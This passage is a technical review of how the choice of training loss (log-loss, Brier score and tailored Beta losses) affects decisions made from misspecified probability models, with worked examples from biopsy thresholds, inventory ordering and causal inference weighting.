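| Model A | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.036 | 0.0113 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.0085 | 0 |

Maximum likelihood selects model A, which sends the high-risk men home. Each of these decisions has a regret of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, or 0.05 averaged over all the men. Training on the Brier score selects model B, which overstates the risk of the low-risk men by 13 percentage points but still sends them home and correctly orders biopsies for the others.

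More data makes the problem worse. Maximum likelihood would select B by chance about 20% of the time with 500 men, but less than 1% of the time with 5,000.

Model A's excess loss comes from thresholds between 0.15 and 0.30, and model B's comes from thresholds between 0.02 and 0.15. Log-loss puts a weight of 21 on a threshold of 0.05 but only 6.25 on a threshold of 0.2, so it penalises B more heavily. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it penalises B less, because B's error covers a slightly shorter range.

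The Brier score selects the better model here only because of where the threshold is. A doctor with a threshold of 0.1 who used model B would order biopsies for all the low-risk men, at an average regret of 0.04, while the regret from using model A would be zero.

Which model maximum likelihood selects also depends on how common each group is. If the low-risk men made up less than 42% of the population instead of half, it would select B, which makes the better decisions at a threshold of 0.2 whatever the proportions. According to Gupta and Huang, when every available model must be wrong somewhere, ordinary training tends to put the errors where cases are rare, while decision-based training puts them where they do little harm.

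Liu gives a similar example with a continuous outcome. A driver chooses between a route with a known cost of 1 and another whose cost depends on a measured condition x, such as the weather. The second route's cost follows a curve, but the model is a straight line. The least-squares line fits most of the data well and crosses the cost of 1 at about x = 4, although the best choice of route changes at about x = 1. Another line fits the data much worse but crosses where the best choice changes, so it gives nearly optimal decisions.

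Accurate predictions still limit regret. Liu lists a general bound which, for the biopsy problem, implies that the regret of a prediction is at most |q − η|. The average of |q − η| is 0.075 for model A and 0.065 for model B, and each model's regret is below its limit.

### One model for all thresholds, or one for each

If no model in the family is right at every threshold, it may help to fit a separate one for each. Buja and colleagues express the possible gain as an inequality. For a proper loss L with weight function w(t),

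min over q of E[L(y, q)] ≥ ∫ min over q of E[L_t(y, q)] · w(t) dt,

where each minimum is over the models in the family. On the left, one model has to serve every threshold. On the right, each threshold has its own best model. The inequality holds because L is the weighted sum of the threshold costs L_t, and a single model can't have a lower cost at any threshold than the best model for that threshold.

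Two doctors with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 illustrate this. Their regrets add up to 0.05 if both use model A and 0.04 if both use model B, but neither has any regret if the first uses A and the second uses B. If the model family contains the true probabilities, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and using separate models does not reduce regret.

Hand and Vinciotti constructed a more striking example in 2003, which Buja and colleagues reproduce. Two inputs are spread evenly over a square, and the true probability rises with the angle around one corner, from 0 along one side to 0.5 along the diagonal and 1 along the other side. The cases with any given probability therefore lie on a straight line through that corner. Logistic regression's boundaries are also straight lines, but the lines for different probabilities are always parallel, so it can match the true boundary exactly for any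 one threshold but not for two at once.

In this example, training on log-loss produces lines parallel to the diagonal because the problem is symmetric between the two classes. The resulting boundary is correct for a threshold of 0.5 but wrong for 0.3. The family also contains a model with no regret at 0.3, and training on a loss tailored to that threshold can come close to it. Buja and colleagues conclude that when a model is biased, separating cases at one threshold is easier than estimating their probabilities.

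The inequality compares the lowest possible losses, so it does not guarantee better decisions on new cases. Each separate fit uses less of the information in the data, and chance can cancel the gain. The separate models can also be inconsistent. For the same man, the model fitted for a threshold of 0.1 might lead to no biopsy while the model fitted for 0.2 leads to one, and no single probability of cancer would justify both decisions.

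### How the degree of misspecification changes the comparison

In practice every model is somewhat wrong, so it is useful to compare the harm from misspecification with the harm from chance. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to fit a model that will guide a decision. The first fits the model by maximum likelihood and then takes the best decision under it. The second selects the model whose decisions would have had the lowest average cost on past data, which amounts to training on the loss C*.

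The theorems cover costs that vary smoothly with the model and decisions that can take a continuous range of values. A standard example is a shop deciding how much stock to order. If each item costs 3 and sells for 10, and unsold items are worthless, the shop should order the quantity that demand stays below on 70% of days.

Suppose daily demand has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, but the shop fits a normal distribution. Maximum likelihood matches the mean and the standard deviation, which are both 10, and leads to an order of about 15.2. The correct order is 12.0, and the error costs the shop about 1.4 per day no matter how much data it has. Training on the cost of past orders finds a normal distribution with the right 70% point, even though the rest of its shape is wrong. If demand really were normal, both methods would approach the right order, but the decision-based method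 would need about 53% more days of data to be as precise.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proved that this reversal is general. In large samples, maximum likelihood has the lowest regret if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the regret of maximum likelihood converges to a level at least as high as that of the decision-based method. The result implies that the slightest misspecification reverses the ranking, but only with unlimited data.

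Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore split the regret by how fast each part shrinks as the number of cases, n, grows.

| Part of the regret | Maximum likelihood | Decision-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Does not shrink | Equal or higher | Equal or lower |
| Shrinks like 1/√n | Usually present if the model is wrong, with an average of zero | None |
| Shrinks like 1/n | Lower if the model is correct or nearly so | Higher if the model is correct or nearly so |

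Even with unlimited data, each method is left with the regret of the best model it could find. Decision-based training minimises this regret directly, so its remaining regret can never be higher than that of maximum likelihood.

The 1/√n part comes from the slope of the expected cost. Decision-based training converges to the parameters that minimize the expected cost, where its slope is zero. Sampling error moves the estimate by order 1/√n, but near a minimum the cost rises with the square of that error, which is of order 1/n. Maximum likelihood converges to different parameters, where the slope may not be zero. If it isn't, the sampling error raises or lowers the cost in proportion to its size, by order 1/√n. These changes average to zero, but they make the regret less predictable.

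The paper calls the advantage in these two parts a "universal double benefit" of decision-based training. Maximum likelihood can compensate only in the 1/n part, where its greater efficiency lowers regret. As a rough illustration, suppose misspecification adds 0.001 to the regret of maximum likelihood and its greater efficiency subtracts 2/n. The efficiency gain then outweighs the misspecification only when there are fewer than 2,000 cases.

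Elmachtoub and colleagues also compare the two methods' chances of a large regret. With enough data, maximum likelihood's regret will almost certainly exceed any given level between the two methods' long-run values, while the regret from decision-based training almost certainly will not. For a nearly correct model, however, maximum likelihood is less likely to produce an extremely large regret, apart from an error in the bound that vanishes as n grows. Between these cases, neither method is always better. The bounds depend on unknown features of the true distribution, so a developer can't use them to calculate which method will do better. Comparing the two fitted models' decision losses on held-out cases is more practical.

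*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studies the boundary between mild and severe misspecification. It lets the distance between the truth and the model family shrink in proportion to n^(−α) as the sample size n grows, and compares that distance with the sampling error, which shrinks like n^(−1/2). With 10,000 cases, the sampling error is on the order of 0.01, so a misspecification of 0.001 is mild and one of 0.1 is severe.

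In their analysis, maximum likelihood has the lowest regret when misspecification is mild relative to sampling error, and the highest when it is severe. When the two errors are similar in size, maximum likelihood has the lowest variance but the highest bias, so either it or decision-based training can have lower regret. A misspecification of 0.01 would be mild with 100 cases and severe with a million, so the case for decision-based training becomes stronger as a dataset grows.

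The kind of misspecification matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that some departures from the family have a negligible effect on decisions. For example, if a departure looks, to a first approximation, like a change in the model's own parameters, fitting compensates for most of the error. A model can therefore fail a statistical test of fit and still give good decisions.

The comparison includes a third method, which uses no model and picks the decision that would have had the lowest loss on the past data. It has the lowest regret when misspecification is severe. A hospital could not easily use it to decide on biopsies, because it needs a separate decision for each combination of age, scan result and blood test, and most combinations are too rare to have their own record of past losses.

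Gupta and Huang's simulations agree with the theory for misspecified models. They fitted a model that could not match the true relation and repeated the experiment 100 times. As the sample grew, the excess regret disappeared when they trained with their own approximation to the decision cost, but not when they trained with least squares. It also remained with three other losses designed for decisions. They attribute this to an assumption behind many such losses, that a good model can predict the outcomes almost exactly. A loss designed for decisions can therefore have the same weakness as maximum likelihood if it approximates the decision cost poorly.

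### Whether to separate inference from decision

These results are relevant to the debate over whether training should take costs into account. One side treats inference and decision as separate tasks, because a likelihood describes how outcomes arise and a cost matrix describes how much each mistake matters. On this view, a statistician can improve the model without deciding how bad it is to miss a cancer.

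The main practical argument for separation is that the same probabilities can be reused when the costs change, as with Elkan's bank. Predictions also reach people the developer never had in mind. Model B in the example is perfect for a doctor with a threshold of 0.2, but it would give a man with a 2% risk an estimate of 15%. If he would accept a biopsy at a risk of 10%, he would have one he did not need.

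Supporters of separation can also treat a conflict between log-loss and decision cost as a sign that the model family is too restrictive. A model with a separate probability for each of the two groups would remove the conflict between A and B. Buja and colleagues themselves expect tailored losses to help flexible models less than linear ones.

Hand and Vinciotti argued instead for fitting the model most closely where the decisions depend on it. A more flexible model is not always an option, since a hospital may have few cases or need a simple score that doctors can check by hand. Gupta and Huang similarly point out that a simple family can contain a model with almost no regret even when it contains nothing close to the true probabilities. The spiral example is such a case at any single threshold.

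Leaving the costs out of training still favours some decision thresholds over others, because log-loss emphasises those near 0 and 1. Buja and colleagues warn that trying to classify well at both extremes can lead to poor classification at both. A misspecified model has to give up accuracy somewhere, and when a developer uses log-loss by default, the weight function of log-loss determines where.

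The same reasoning applies to collecting data. In Liu's route example, observations near x = 1 are more useful than those with x above 4 because they help to locate the point at which the decision changes. Observations above 4 improve the fit of the line, but the best route there is already obvious. If the straight line were the correct model, observations far from x = 1 would help to locate the decision point too, so this advice also depends on how far one trusts the model.

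The argument for separation is convincing for a bank with thousands of thresholds. It is weaker for a biopsy model if nearly all patients have thresholds between 10% and 40%, as Vickers and colleagues guess, because the model can serve these patients without being accurate at a threshold of 1%. Separation and tailoring are also partly compatible, because a loss can spread its weight over the whole plausible range of thresholds instead of concentrating it on one.

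### Exact and approximate Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics provides a formal argument for separating inference from decision-making. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the model's parameters and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Since the posterior depends on the prior and the data but not on the loss, one can compute it once and use it for any decision.

This argument assumes the model is correct. If models A and B had equal prior probabilities, then with data from 5,000 men the exact posterior would almost always put nearly all its probability on A. A doctor using a threshold of 0.2 would then send the high-risk men home. An exact posterior makes the best use of the assumptions and the data, but it can't correct assumptions that rule out the true model.

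Even when the model is right, the exact posterior is usually too hard to compute. A common alternative is variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The family rarely contains the posterior, so misspecification is again a problem. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) argues that the approximation should then take the loss into account.

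They illustrate this with the operator of a nuclear power plant who does not know the plant's exact temperature. Shutting down has a moderate cost, and running the plant above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The posterior has a large peak at a safe temperature and a small one near the critical temperature, but the operator approximates it with a normal distribution, which has only one peak.

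Suppose the posterior puts 90% of its probability around 300 degrees and 10% around 400, each with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The critical temperature is 380 degrees. If a meltdown has a loss of 1 and a shutdown has a loss of 0.05, the operator should shut down when the probability of exceeding 380 degrees is above 5%.

| Distribution | Probability above 380 degrees | Decision |
|---|---|---|
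| Exact posterior | 9.8% | Shut down |
| Normal distribution fitted to the main peak | Almost 0 | Keep running |
| Normal distribution with the posterior's mean and variance | 1.3% | Keep running |

The two normal distributions correspond to the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Standard variational inference uses the direction that favours the main peak. Both approximations lead to the wrong decision. Any normal distribution that puts more than 5% of its probability above 380 degrees would lead to the right one, and the many that do are equally good for this purpose.

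To compare approximations, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues define a divergence based on the loss. For a posterior P and an approximation Q, it is

d_L(P, Q) = R_P(a_Q) − R_P(a_P),

where R_P(a) is the expected loss of action a under P, and a_P and a_Q are the best actions under P and Q. This is the regret of acting on Q when P is correct. If the action is to announce a whole probability distribution and the loss is log-loss, d_L equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q. The usual measure of closeness is therefore the right one for a particular decision problem, though seldom for the one at hand.

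Minimising d_L directly would require the exact posterior, so the proposed algorithm alternates between two steps. One step chooses the best actions under the current approximation, and the other updates the approximation using both the posterior and the losses of those actions. A user-set constant determines how much the losses count, and at very large values the method becomes ordinary variational inference. In small classification experiments, the method performed better than an approximation that ignored the losses, and the gain was clearer when the two kinds of mistake had different losses.

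*Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) extends the idea from choices among a few classes to decisions on a continuous scale. It presents the method as an adjustment to the approximate posterior, which should remain almost as accurate. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) corrects the predicted probabilities after approximate inference is complete. This keeps the two tasks more separate, because the decision loss is used only in that last step.

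With enough data, the correction may become unnecessary. *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes* (Jaiswal and Honnappa, 2019) proves that decisions from the loss-calibrated method and from ordinary variational inference both approach the best decisions for the true parameters as the sample grows. The posterior typically narrows around those parameters with more data, and even a simple distribution can approximate a narrow peak. More data can therefore remove the error from approximating the posterior, whereas in the choice between models A and B it only made the wrong model more certain to be chosen.

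## Shaping a proper loss for a known use of the probabilities

In the choice between models A and B, log-loss selected the worse model for a threshold of 0.2 because it puts so much weight on thresholds near zero. A designer who knows how people will use the probabilities can choose a different weight function and derive the training loss from it. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring the loss. It takes four steps:

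1. List the decisions and their costs, and work out the thresholds.
2. Choose a weight function w(t) that is large at the thresholds that matter and small at the others.
3. Integrate it, as in the mixture theorem, to get L0(q) and L1(q), the losses for the two outcomes.
4. Choose an output mapping, the function that turns the model's raw score into a probability.

Suppose a hospital believes that its patients' biopsy thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 40%. The simplest weight function is 1 in that range and 0 outside it, which gives the following losses.

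| Prediction q | L0(q), no cancer | L1(q), cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | (q² − 0.01)/2 | ((1 − q)² − 0.36)/2 |
| Above 0.4 | 0.075 | 0 |

Inside the range, this loss is half the Brier score minus a constant. Outside it, the loss is flat, so predictions of 2% and 8% have the same loss, as they should if no patient would act differently on them. But training follows the slope of the loss, which is zero where the loss is flat. If an early version of the model gives a man with cancer a 5% risk, his case does nothing to raise the prediction. Giving every threshold at least a little weight solves this problem and makes the loss strictly proper.

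The weight function should also reflect how large the costs are at each threshold. The threshold cost L_t assumes that the two costs add up to 1. Suppose instead that an unnecessary biopsy costs every patient 1 unit. For a patient with threshold t, a missed cancer then costs (1 − t)/t, and the two costs add up to 1/t. The hospital should therefore multiply the share of patients at each threshold by 1/t, which makes a patient with a threshold of 0.1 count four times as much as one with a threshold of 0.4. *Learning cost sensitive binary classification rules* (Rybizki, 2014) presents the general rule, due to Hand, that the weight at t is the density of thresholds at t times the average sum of the two costs there.

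### The Beta family

Buja and colleagues recommend weight functions with the shape of a Beta distribution,

w(t) = t^(α−1) · (1 − t)^(β−1).

Several familiar losses belong to this family, apart from constant factors.

| α and β | Loss |
|---|---|
| Both −½ | Boosting loss |
| Both 0 | Log-loss |
| Both 1 | Brier score |
| Both towards infinity, in a fixed ratio | Misclassification cost at the threshold α/(α + β) |

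When α and β are positive, the average threshold under this weight function is α/(α + β), so the ratio of α to β sets the target, m. For a target of 0.2, β must be four times α. For a given target, a larger sum α + β narrows the weight function, whose standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1)).

| α | β | Standard deviation | Share of weight between 0.1 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.16 | 53% |
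| 2 | 8 | 0.12 | 70% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.09 | 86% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.04 | Over 99% |

Rybizki interprets the width as expressing how sure the designer is about the costs. Buja and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, fitting the model with several widths and keeping the width that gives the lowest decision cost on held-out cases.

With α = 2 and β = 8, the weight function has a mean of 0.2 but peaks at a threshold of 0.125. A designer can put the peak at the target t instead by setting (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) equal to t, though this makes little difference when α and β are large. With the peak at t, a small excess training loss implies a small regret at t. If the prediction and the true probability η are on opposite sides of t, the decision has a regret of |η − t|. Every threshold between η and t has a weight of at least w(η), so the excess training loss is at least ½ · w(η) · (η − t)².

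In 2003, Hand and Vinciotti tailored logistic regression by changing its fitting algorithm to give more weight to cases with predictions near the threshold. Buja and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimising a proper loss with a bell-shaped weight function. As the bell widens, the loss approaches the Brier score, but it never approaches log-loss, which is the efficient choice when the model is correct. The Beta family includes both the Brier score and log-loss. Vinciotti and Hand report that a "local" method of this kind gave better credit scorecards than standard methods on real banking data.

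### What a narrow weight costs

A narrow weight function uses less of the information in the data. In the screening example from the previous section, training on the Brier score needed 65% more men than training on log-loss. A Beta loss with α = 2 and β = 8 needs 72% more, and one with α = 4 and β = 16 needs 92% more.

Narrow weights also make the loss harder to minimise. If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual S-shaped function, the slope of a Beta loss with respect to the score is

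q^(α+1) · (1 − q)^β when y = 0, and −q^α · (1 − q)^(β+1) when y = 1.

For the loss to be convex, neither slope can fall as q rises. The first condition rules out a positive β and the second rules out a positive α. Buja and colleagues prove that the loss is convex exactly when α and β are both between −1 and 0. Log-loss just meets this requirement. The Brier score doesn't, nor does any Beta loss with its weight concentrated around a target.

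With α = 2 and β = 8, for example, the loss gradient with respect to the logit for a man with cancer is only about a fifty-ninth as large at a prediction of 1% as at 20%. If the model gives many men with cancer very low predictions early in training, it may never correct them. Rybizki found that fitting became unstable when α and β were very large.

Buja and colleagues argue that the danger is smaller if the model's predictions are closer to the target than the true probabilities are. In that case, the same term that can destroy convexity makes the estimates more stable. Because an overfitted model's predictions are too far from the target, Buja and colleagues suggest slightly shrinking all the coefficients except the intercept, which has to stay free so that the predictions can match the true probabilities near the target.

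### The canonical link

A different output mapping can restore convexity. The link F(q) is the score that corresponds to the probability q, and the output mapping is its inverse. The slope of a proper loss with respect to the score is (q − y) · w(q) times the rate at which q changes with the score. Suppose the designer chooses the link so that

F′(q) = w(q).

Then q changes at a rate of 1/w(q), the weights cancel, and the slope is q − y. Since q rises with the score, so does the slope, and the loss is convex in the score. This choice is the canonical link. (For a linear model, the loss is then convex in the coefficients too. A neural network's loss is still not convex in the network's weights.)

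For log-loss, integrating 1/(q(1 − q)) gives the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), so the canonical mapping is the S-shaped function used in logistic regression. For the Brier score, the canonical link is linear.

The drawback of the straight line is that a weighted sum of inputs can fall outside the limited range of scores that correspond to probabilities between 0 and 1. Every Beta loss with positive α and β has the same problem, because the integral of its weight function is finite. Buja and colleagues therefore keep the S-shaped function in their experiments and accept a loss that is not convex. Canonical links work best when the weight grows quickly enough near 0 and 1 for the score to range over all numbers. Reid and Williamson give a general condition on the link and weight function for convexity, which a designer can use to check other combinations.

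With the canonical link, tailoring the weight function affects the fit only through the shape of the curve that turns scores into probabilities. A linear model fitted with this link satisfies Σ (yₙ − qₙ) · xₙ = 0 whatever the weight function is, so no case gets extra weight in this equation.

### Tests on linear models

Buja and colleagues tested tailoring on Hand and Vinciotti's example from the previous section, in which the true probability rises like a spiral staircase. They simulated 4,000 cases and fitted a linear model using a Beta loss with a target of 0.3. The boundary was close to the correct one, unlike the boundary from log-loss. (The paper gives inconsistent values of α and β for this experiment and the next, but α/(α + β) always equals the stated target.) The result shows only that tailoring can work, because Hand and Vinciotti designed the example to make logistic regression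 fail.

The second experiment used real data on diabetes among the Pima, a Native American people. After removing cases with impossible values, Buja and colleagues had 724 left. They split these at random 400 times into a training set with 80% of the cases and a test set with the rest. They trained a linear model on log-loss for 200 of the splits and on a Beta loss with a target of 0.9 for the other 200. They compared the two sets of decision costs at four thresholds.

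| Threshold | Tailored loss compared with log-loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | Slightly worse |
| 0.80 | No significant difference |
| 0.90 | Better, with borderline significance |
| 0.95 | Significantly better |

The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is modest. The only clear gain is at a threshold where a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed case, which would be unusual in medicine. All 400 splits also reuse the same 724 people, so the significance test is little evidence of how the method would do on another population.

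Rybizki's simulations have two equally common classes and six inputs. A false positive costs 10 and a false negative costs 100, so the threshold is 1/11, and the tailored loss is a Beta loss with α = 1 and β = 10. In the first set, logistic regression is the correct model, which should favour log-loss. In the second, the classes differ in spread as well as average, so a linear model is wrong. The table gives the average cost per case over 500 repetitions for linear models fitted by boosting.

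| Linear model | Training cases | Log-loss | Beta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 4.05 | 4.57 |
| Correct | 200 | 3.88 | 4.13 |
| Wrong | 100 | 4.95 | 4.66 |
| Wrong | 200 | 4.96 | 4.53 |

Acting on every case without a model would cost 5.00. When the linear model is wrong, training with log-loss barely improves on that, while the tailored loss lowers the cost by nearly 10% with 200 cases. But with the same 200 cases, a loss that rewards only correct ranking and ignores the costs did almost as well, at 4.57.

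### Inverse probability weighting

Some uses of probabilities involve no threshold. For example, inverse probability weighting estimates the effect of a treatment from ordinary medical records, where patients who get the treatment usually differ from those who do not. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and later rates each patient's health out of 100.

| Patients | Probability of treatment | Treated | Untreated | Rating if treated | Rating if untreated |
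|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mild cases | 0.2 | 100 | 400 | 90 | 80 |
| 500 severe cases | 0.8 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 40 |

The treatment raises every patient's rating by 10 points. But doctors gave it mostly to severe cases, so treated patients average 58 and untreated ones 72, and the treatment appears to do harm.

To correct for this, the method divides each treated patient's rating by the probability of being treated, and each untreated patient's rating by the probability of not being treated. Each of the 100 treated mild cases then counts five times, and together they represent all 500 mild cases. The weighted average for treatment is (100 × 90/0.2 + 400 × 50/0.8)/1,000 = 70. The same calculation gives 60 for no treatment, and the difference of 10 is the true effect. The method assumes that the records include everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and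 that every patient had some chance of each option.

In practice, a classifier has to estimate the probability of treatment. Let η now be the true probability that a patient gets the treatment and q the predicted one. If η is 1% and q is 0.5%, a treated patient gets a weight of 200 instead of 100. The same error of half a percentage point at η = 50% changes the weight by only 1%. A few patients with very small predicted probabilities can therefore dominate the estimate.

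### Matching the curvature of the error

*Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2026) derives a loss for this use. The derivation starts from the mean squared error of the estimated effect, which is the estimate's squared bias plus its variance.

For the bias, consider patients with a true probability η. A fraction η of them get the treatment and each counts 1/q times, so as a group they count η/q times as much as they should. Squaring the error gives (η/q − 1)². For the variance, each treated patient's weight is wrong by 1/q − 1/η, and a fraction η of the patients are treated, which gives η · (1/q − 1/η)². Untreated patients contribute the same two terms with 1 − η and 1 − q in place of η and q. If the outcomes are not too variable and other patients' data determine each patient's q, the mean squared error is at most a constant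 plus a multiple of the average of

D(η, q) = (η/q − 1)² + η · (1/q − 1/η)² + the two terms for untreated patients.

The next step is to see how D behaves when q is close to η. The first term equals (q − η)²/q², which is approximately (q − η)²/η². The second equals (q − η)²/(η · q²), or approximately (q − η)²/η³. A proper loss has an excess of about ½ · w(η) · (q − η)² for a small error, so the two match if

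w(t) = 2 · [1/t² + 1/(1 − t)² + 1/t³ + 1/(1 − t)³].

The squares come from the bias and the cubes from the variance. Integrating w gives the loss for a treated patient,

L1(q) = 1/q² − 2/(1 − q) + 2 · log(q(1 − q)),

and L0(q) is the same with q and 1 − q swapped. The same method works for any error that has a bound of this kind with a smooth minimum at q = η.

| t | w(t) for log-loss | w(t) for the tailored loss |
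|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2,205 |
| 0.01 | 101 | About 2 million |

Log-loss puts too much weight on extreme probabilities for biopsies but far too little for inverse probability weighting, where it can even rank errors in the wrong order. When the true probability is 1%, predicting 0.5% doubles a patient's weight and gives D = 101, while predicting 2% halves the weight and does less damage, with D = 25. The tailored loss ranks these errors correctly, with excesses of 100.6 and 25.4, but log-loss ranks the second as worse, with excesses of 0.0019 and 0.0031.

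The variance terms match exactly for errors of any size, because η · (1/q − 1/η)² is the excess of a proper loss. Plaud and colleagues caution that the match holds only near the true probability, but this limit applies only to the bias terms, which are approximate.

The balance between bias and variance is less well founded. In the derivation, the variance bound shrinks as the number of patients grows, but the bias bound does not. Plaud and colleagues replace both multipliers with the larger one, so the loss balances bias and variance the same way for a hundred patients as for a million. They also tried a simpler loss with only the bias terms, which did better on one benchmark and worse on the hardest one.

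The new loss also has no lower limit, because the loss for a treated patient falls towards minus infinity as q approaches 1. In 2005, Buja and colleagues knew of no proposed loss with this property. A model flexible enough to separate treated from untreated patients perfectly could lower its training loss without limit, so it would need early stopping or regularisation.

The weight grows so fast near 0 and 1 that the output mapping becomes essential. When Plaud and colleagues trained a linear model on this loss with the S-shaped function, the slopes reached about 10²⁴ within a few steps. With the canonical link they stayed below 0.28. This link is

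z = 1/(1 − q)² − 1/q² + 2/(1 − q) − 2/q,

where z is the score. To turn a score into a probability, the computer solves the equation u⁴ − 12u² − 16u − z² = 0, takes the largest root, and calculates q = ½ · (1 ± √(1 − 4/u)), with a plus sign for positive scores and a minus sign for negative ones. The mapping approaches 0 and 1 very slowly. A score of 10 gives a probability of about 0.67, compared with 0.99995 for the S-shaped function, and a probability of 0.99 requires a score of about 10,200.

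### Results in causal inference

Plaud and colleagues first tested linear models on three benchmarks with known effects. IHDP has records of 747 children, some of whom received home visits, and Jobs is about job training. Both combine real inputs with simulated outcomes. Kang–Schafer is entirely simulated and deliberately difficult, because the models receive only distorted versions of the true inputs and many probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

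They compared the new loss with log-loss and six other methods. Two of these limit the effect of extreme predictions, either by moving them to a less extreme value (clipping) or by dropping those patients (trimming). The other four are designed to make the treated and untreated groups similar after weighting. They also tested two refinements of the weighted estimate. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, and the augmented estimator (AIPW) adds a separate model of the outcomes. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated effect.

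| Benchmark | Estimator | Log-loss | Tailored loss | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang–Schafer | Plain weighting | 66.90 | 2.68 | 4.13 |
| Kang–Schafer | Hájek | 8.12 | 1.95 | 5.75 |
| Kang–Schafer | AIPW | 46.51 | 5.07 | 5.75 |
| IHDP | Plain weighting | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| IHDP | Hájek | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| IHDP | AIPW | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Jobs | Plain weighting | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
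| Jobs | Hájek | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Jobs | AIPW | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The tailored loss was the best method by a wide margin on Kang–Schafer, although its errors still ranged from about a fifth to half of the true effect of 10. On IHDP, log-loss did better with both refined estimators. On Jobs, dropping the patients with extreme predictions beat the tailored loss every time. The paper's claim that its loss "consistently outperforms" the alternatives is therefore too strong. The results support using the tailored loss when some probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and the model is wrong.

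The experiments also don't show why the tailored loss works, because they always paired it with the new mapping and paired log-loss with the S-shaped function. For linear models, both combinations solve the same equation, so the whole difference comes from the shape of the new mapping, which makes extreme predictions rare. Zhao's 2019 loss, one of the balancing methods, is also a tailored proper loss, but it used the S-shaped function. Its error on Kang–Schafer with plain weighting was 102.

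A further test replaced log-loss with the tailored loss in two more flexible models, a small neural network and boosted trees. It used 32 simulated problems with 4,802 patients and 58 inputs, and three estimators for each problem, for 96 comparisons per model. According to the paper's text, the tailored loss improved the neural network's estimate in 95 of them, but the paper's full results table shows fewer improvements.

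| Model | Lower error with tailored loss | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 83 | 4 | 9 |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 19 | 15 |

The gains were largest where the true probabilities were most extreme, but in many of these problems the choice of model mattered more than the choice of loss. In one of them, the tailored loss reduced the network's error with plain weighting from 1.73 to 1.58, while boosted trees had an error of 0.42 with log-loss and 0.10 with the tailored loss. The extra computation added about 2% to the network's training time but made the trees take five times as long to train.

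### Where tailoring gains little

Tailoring changes where a model makes its errors, so it helps little when the errors are small everywhere, as they are for a flexible model with plenty of data. Rybizki cites a 2005 dissertation by Shen, one of Buja's co-authors, which found that Beta losses were less beneficial than log-loss or reweighted classes when boosting used complex trees. Tailoring can still help a misspecified linear model, however much data there is. The boosted trees in the causal tests are a partial exception among flexible models, because their errors mattered most at probabilities near 0 and 1, where even a large dataset contains few cases of the rarer class.

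A tailored loss can also make a single decision tree easier to read. A tree-growing algorithm chooses each split to reduce the lowest achievable loss, M, so any proper loss gives a splitting rule. Buja and colleagues grew a tree on the Pima data with a weight function concentrated on high probabilities. It separated small high-risk groups one after another, starting with everyone whose blood glucose was above 166, 86% of whom had diabetes. The tree was easier to read than a standard one, but it misclassified 25% of cases at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 22% for the standard tree.

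Uncertain costs also reduce the possible gain, because a designer who is unsure of the threshold has to widen the weight function, which makes the loss more like a standard one. Small mistakes about the costs seem harmless. Rybizki repeated the evaluation with costs of 9 and 110, and of 11 and 90, while keeping the assumed costs at 10 and 100. When the linear model was wrong, the Beta loss still led to lower costs than log-loss. A larger mistake can cancel the benefit. For example, the diabetes model tailored to a threshold of 0.9 did slightly worse than log-loss at 0.5.

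A hospital can also train its models in the usual way and use a tailored loss only to choose between them. Rybizki tested both uses on decision trees, which an algorithm first grows and then prunes to a simpler version. In the first set of simulations, with 100 training cases, trees grown by a standard rule had a cost of 7.33 per case when pruned using the number of misclassified cases, and 5.05 when pruned using the Beta loss. Using the Beta loss to grow the trees as well raised the cost to 5.19. Rybizki concludes that cost-sensitive losses are more promising for selecting a model than for fitting one. However, all of these trees did worse than acting on every case.

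## Training directly on the cost of decisions

A tailored loss approaches the cost of the doctor's decision as its weight function narrows to a single threshold. Training on that cost from the start is difficult in practice because the cost is a step function of the prediction, flat on both sides of the threshold. With a biopsy threshold of 0.2, for example, the loss for a man with cancer is 0.8 if his prediction is below 0.2 and 0 otherwise.

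Training has no slope to follow for any man whose prediction is not exactly 20%, just as on the flat parts of a tailored loss. Over a whole population, the average cost does change smoothly with the model's weights, because the men's predictions cross the threshold one after another. But training averages the slopes of individual losses, and since these are zero, so is their average. Searching for the best model without slopes is no easier. Gupta and Huang cite a proof that minimising the decision cost on a dataset is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to do it in a reasonable time when the dataset is large.

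The decision cost is also not strictly proper, so even a model that minimizes it would not be guaranteed to give usable probabilities. Researchers have replaced the step function with a loss that is easier to minimize, smoothed it, or added it to a loss that already has useful gradients.

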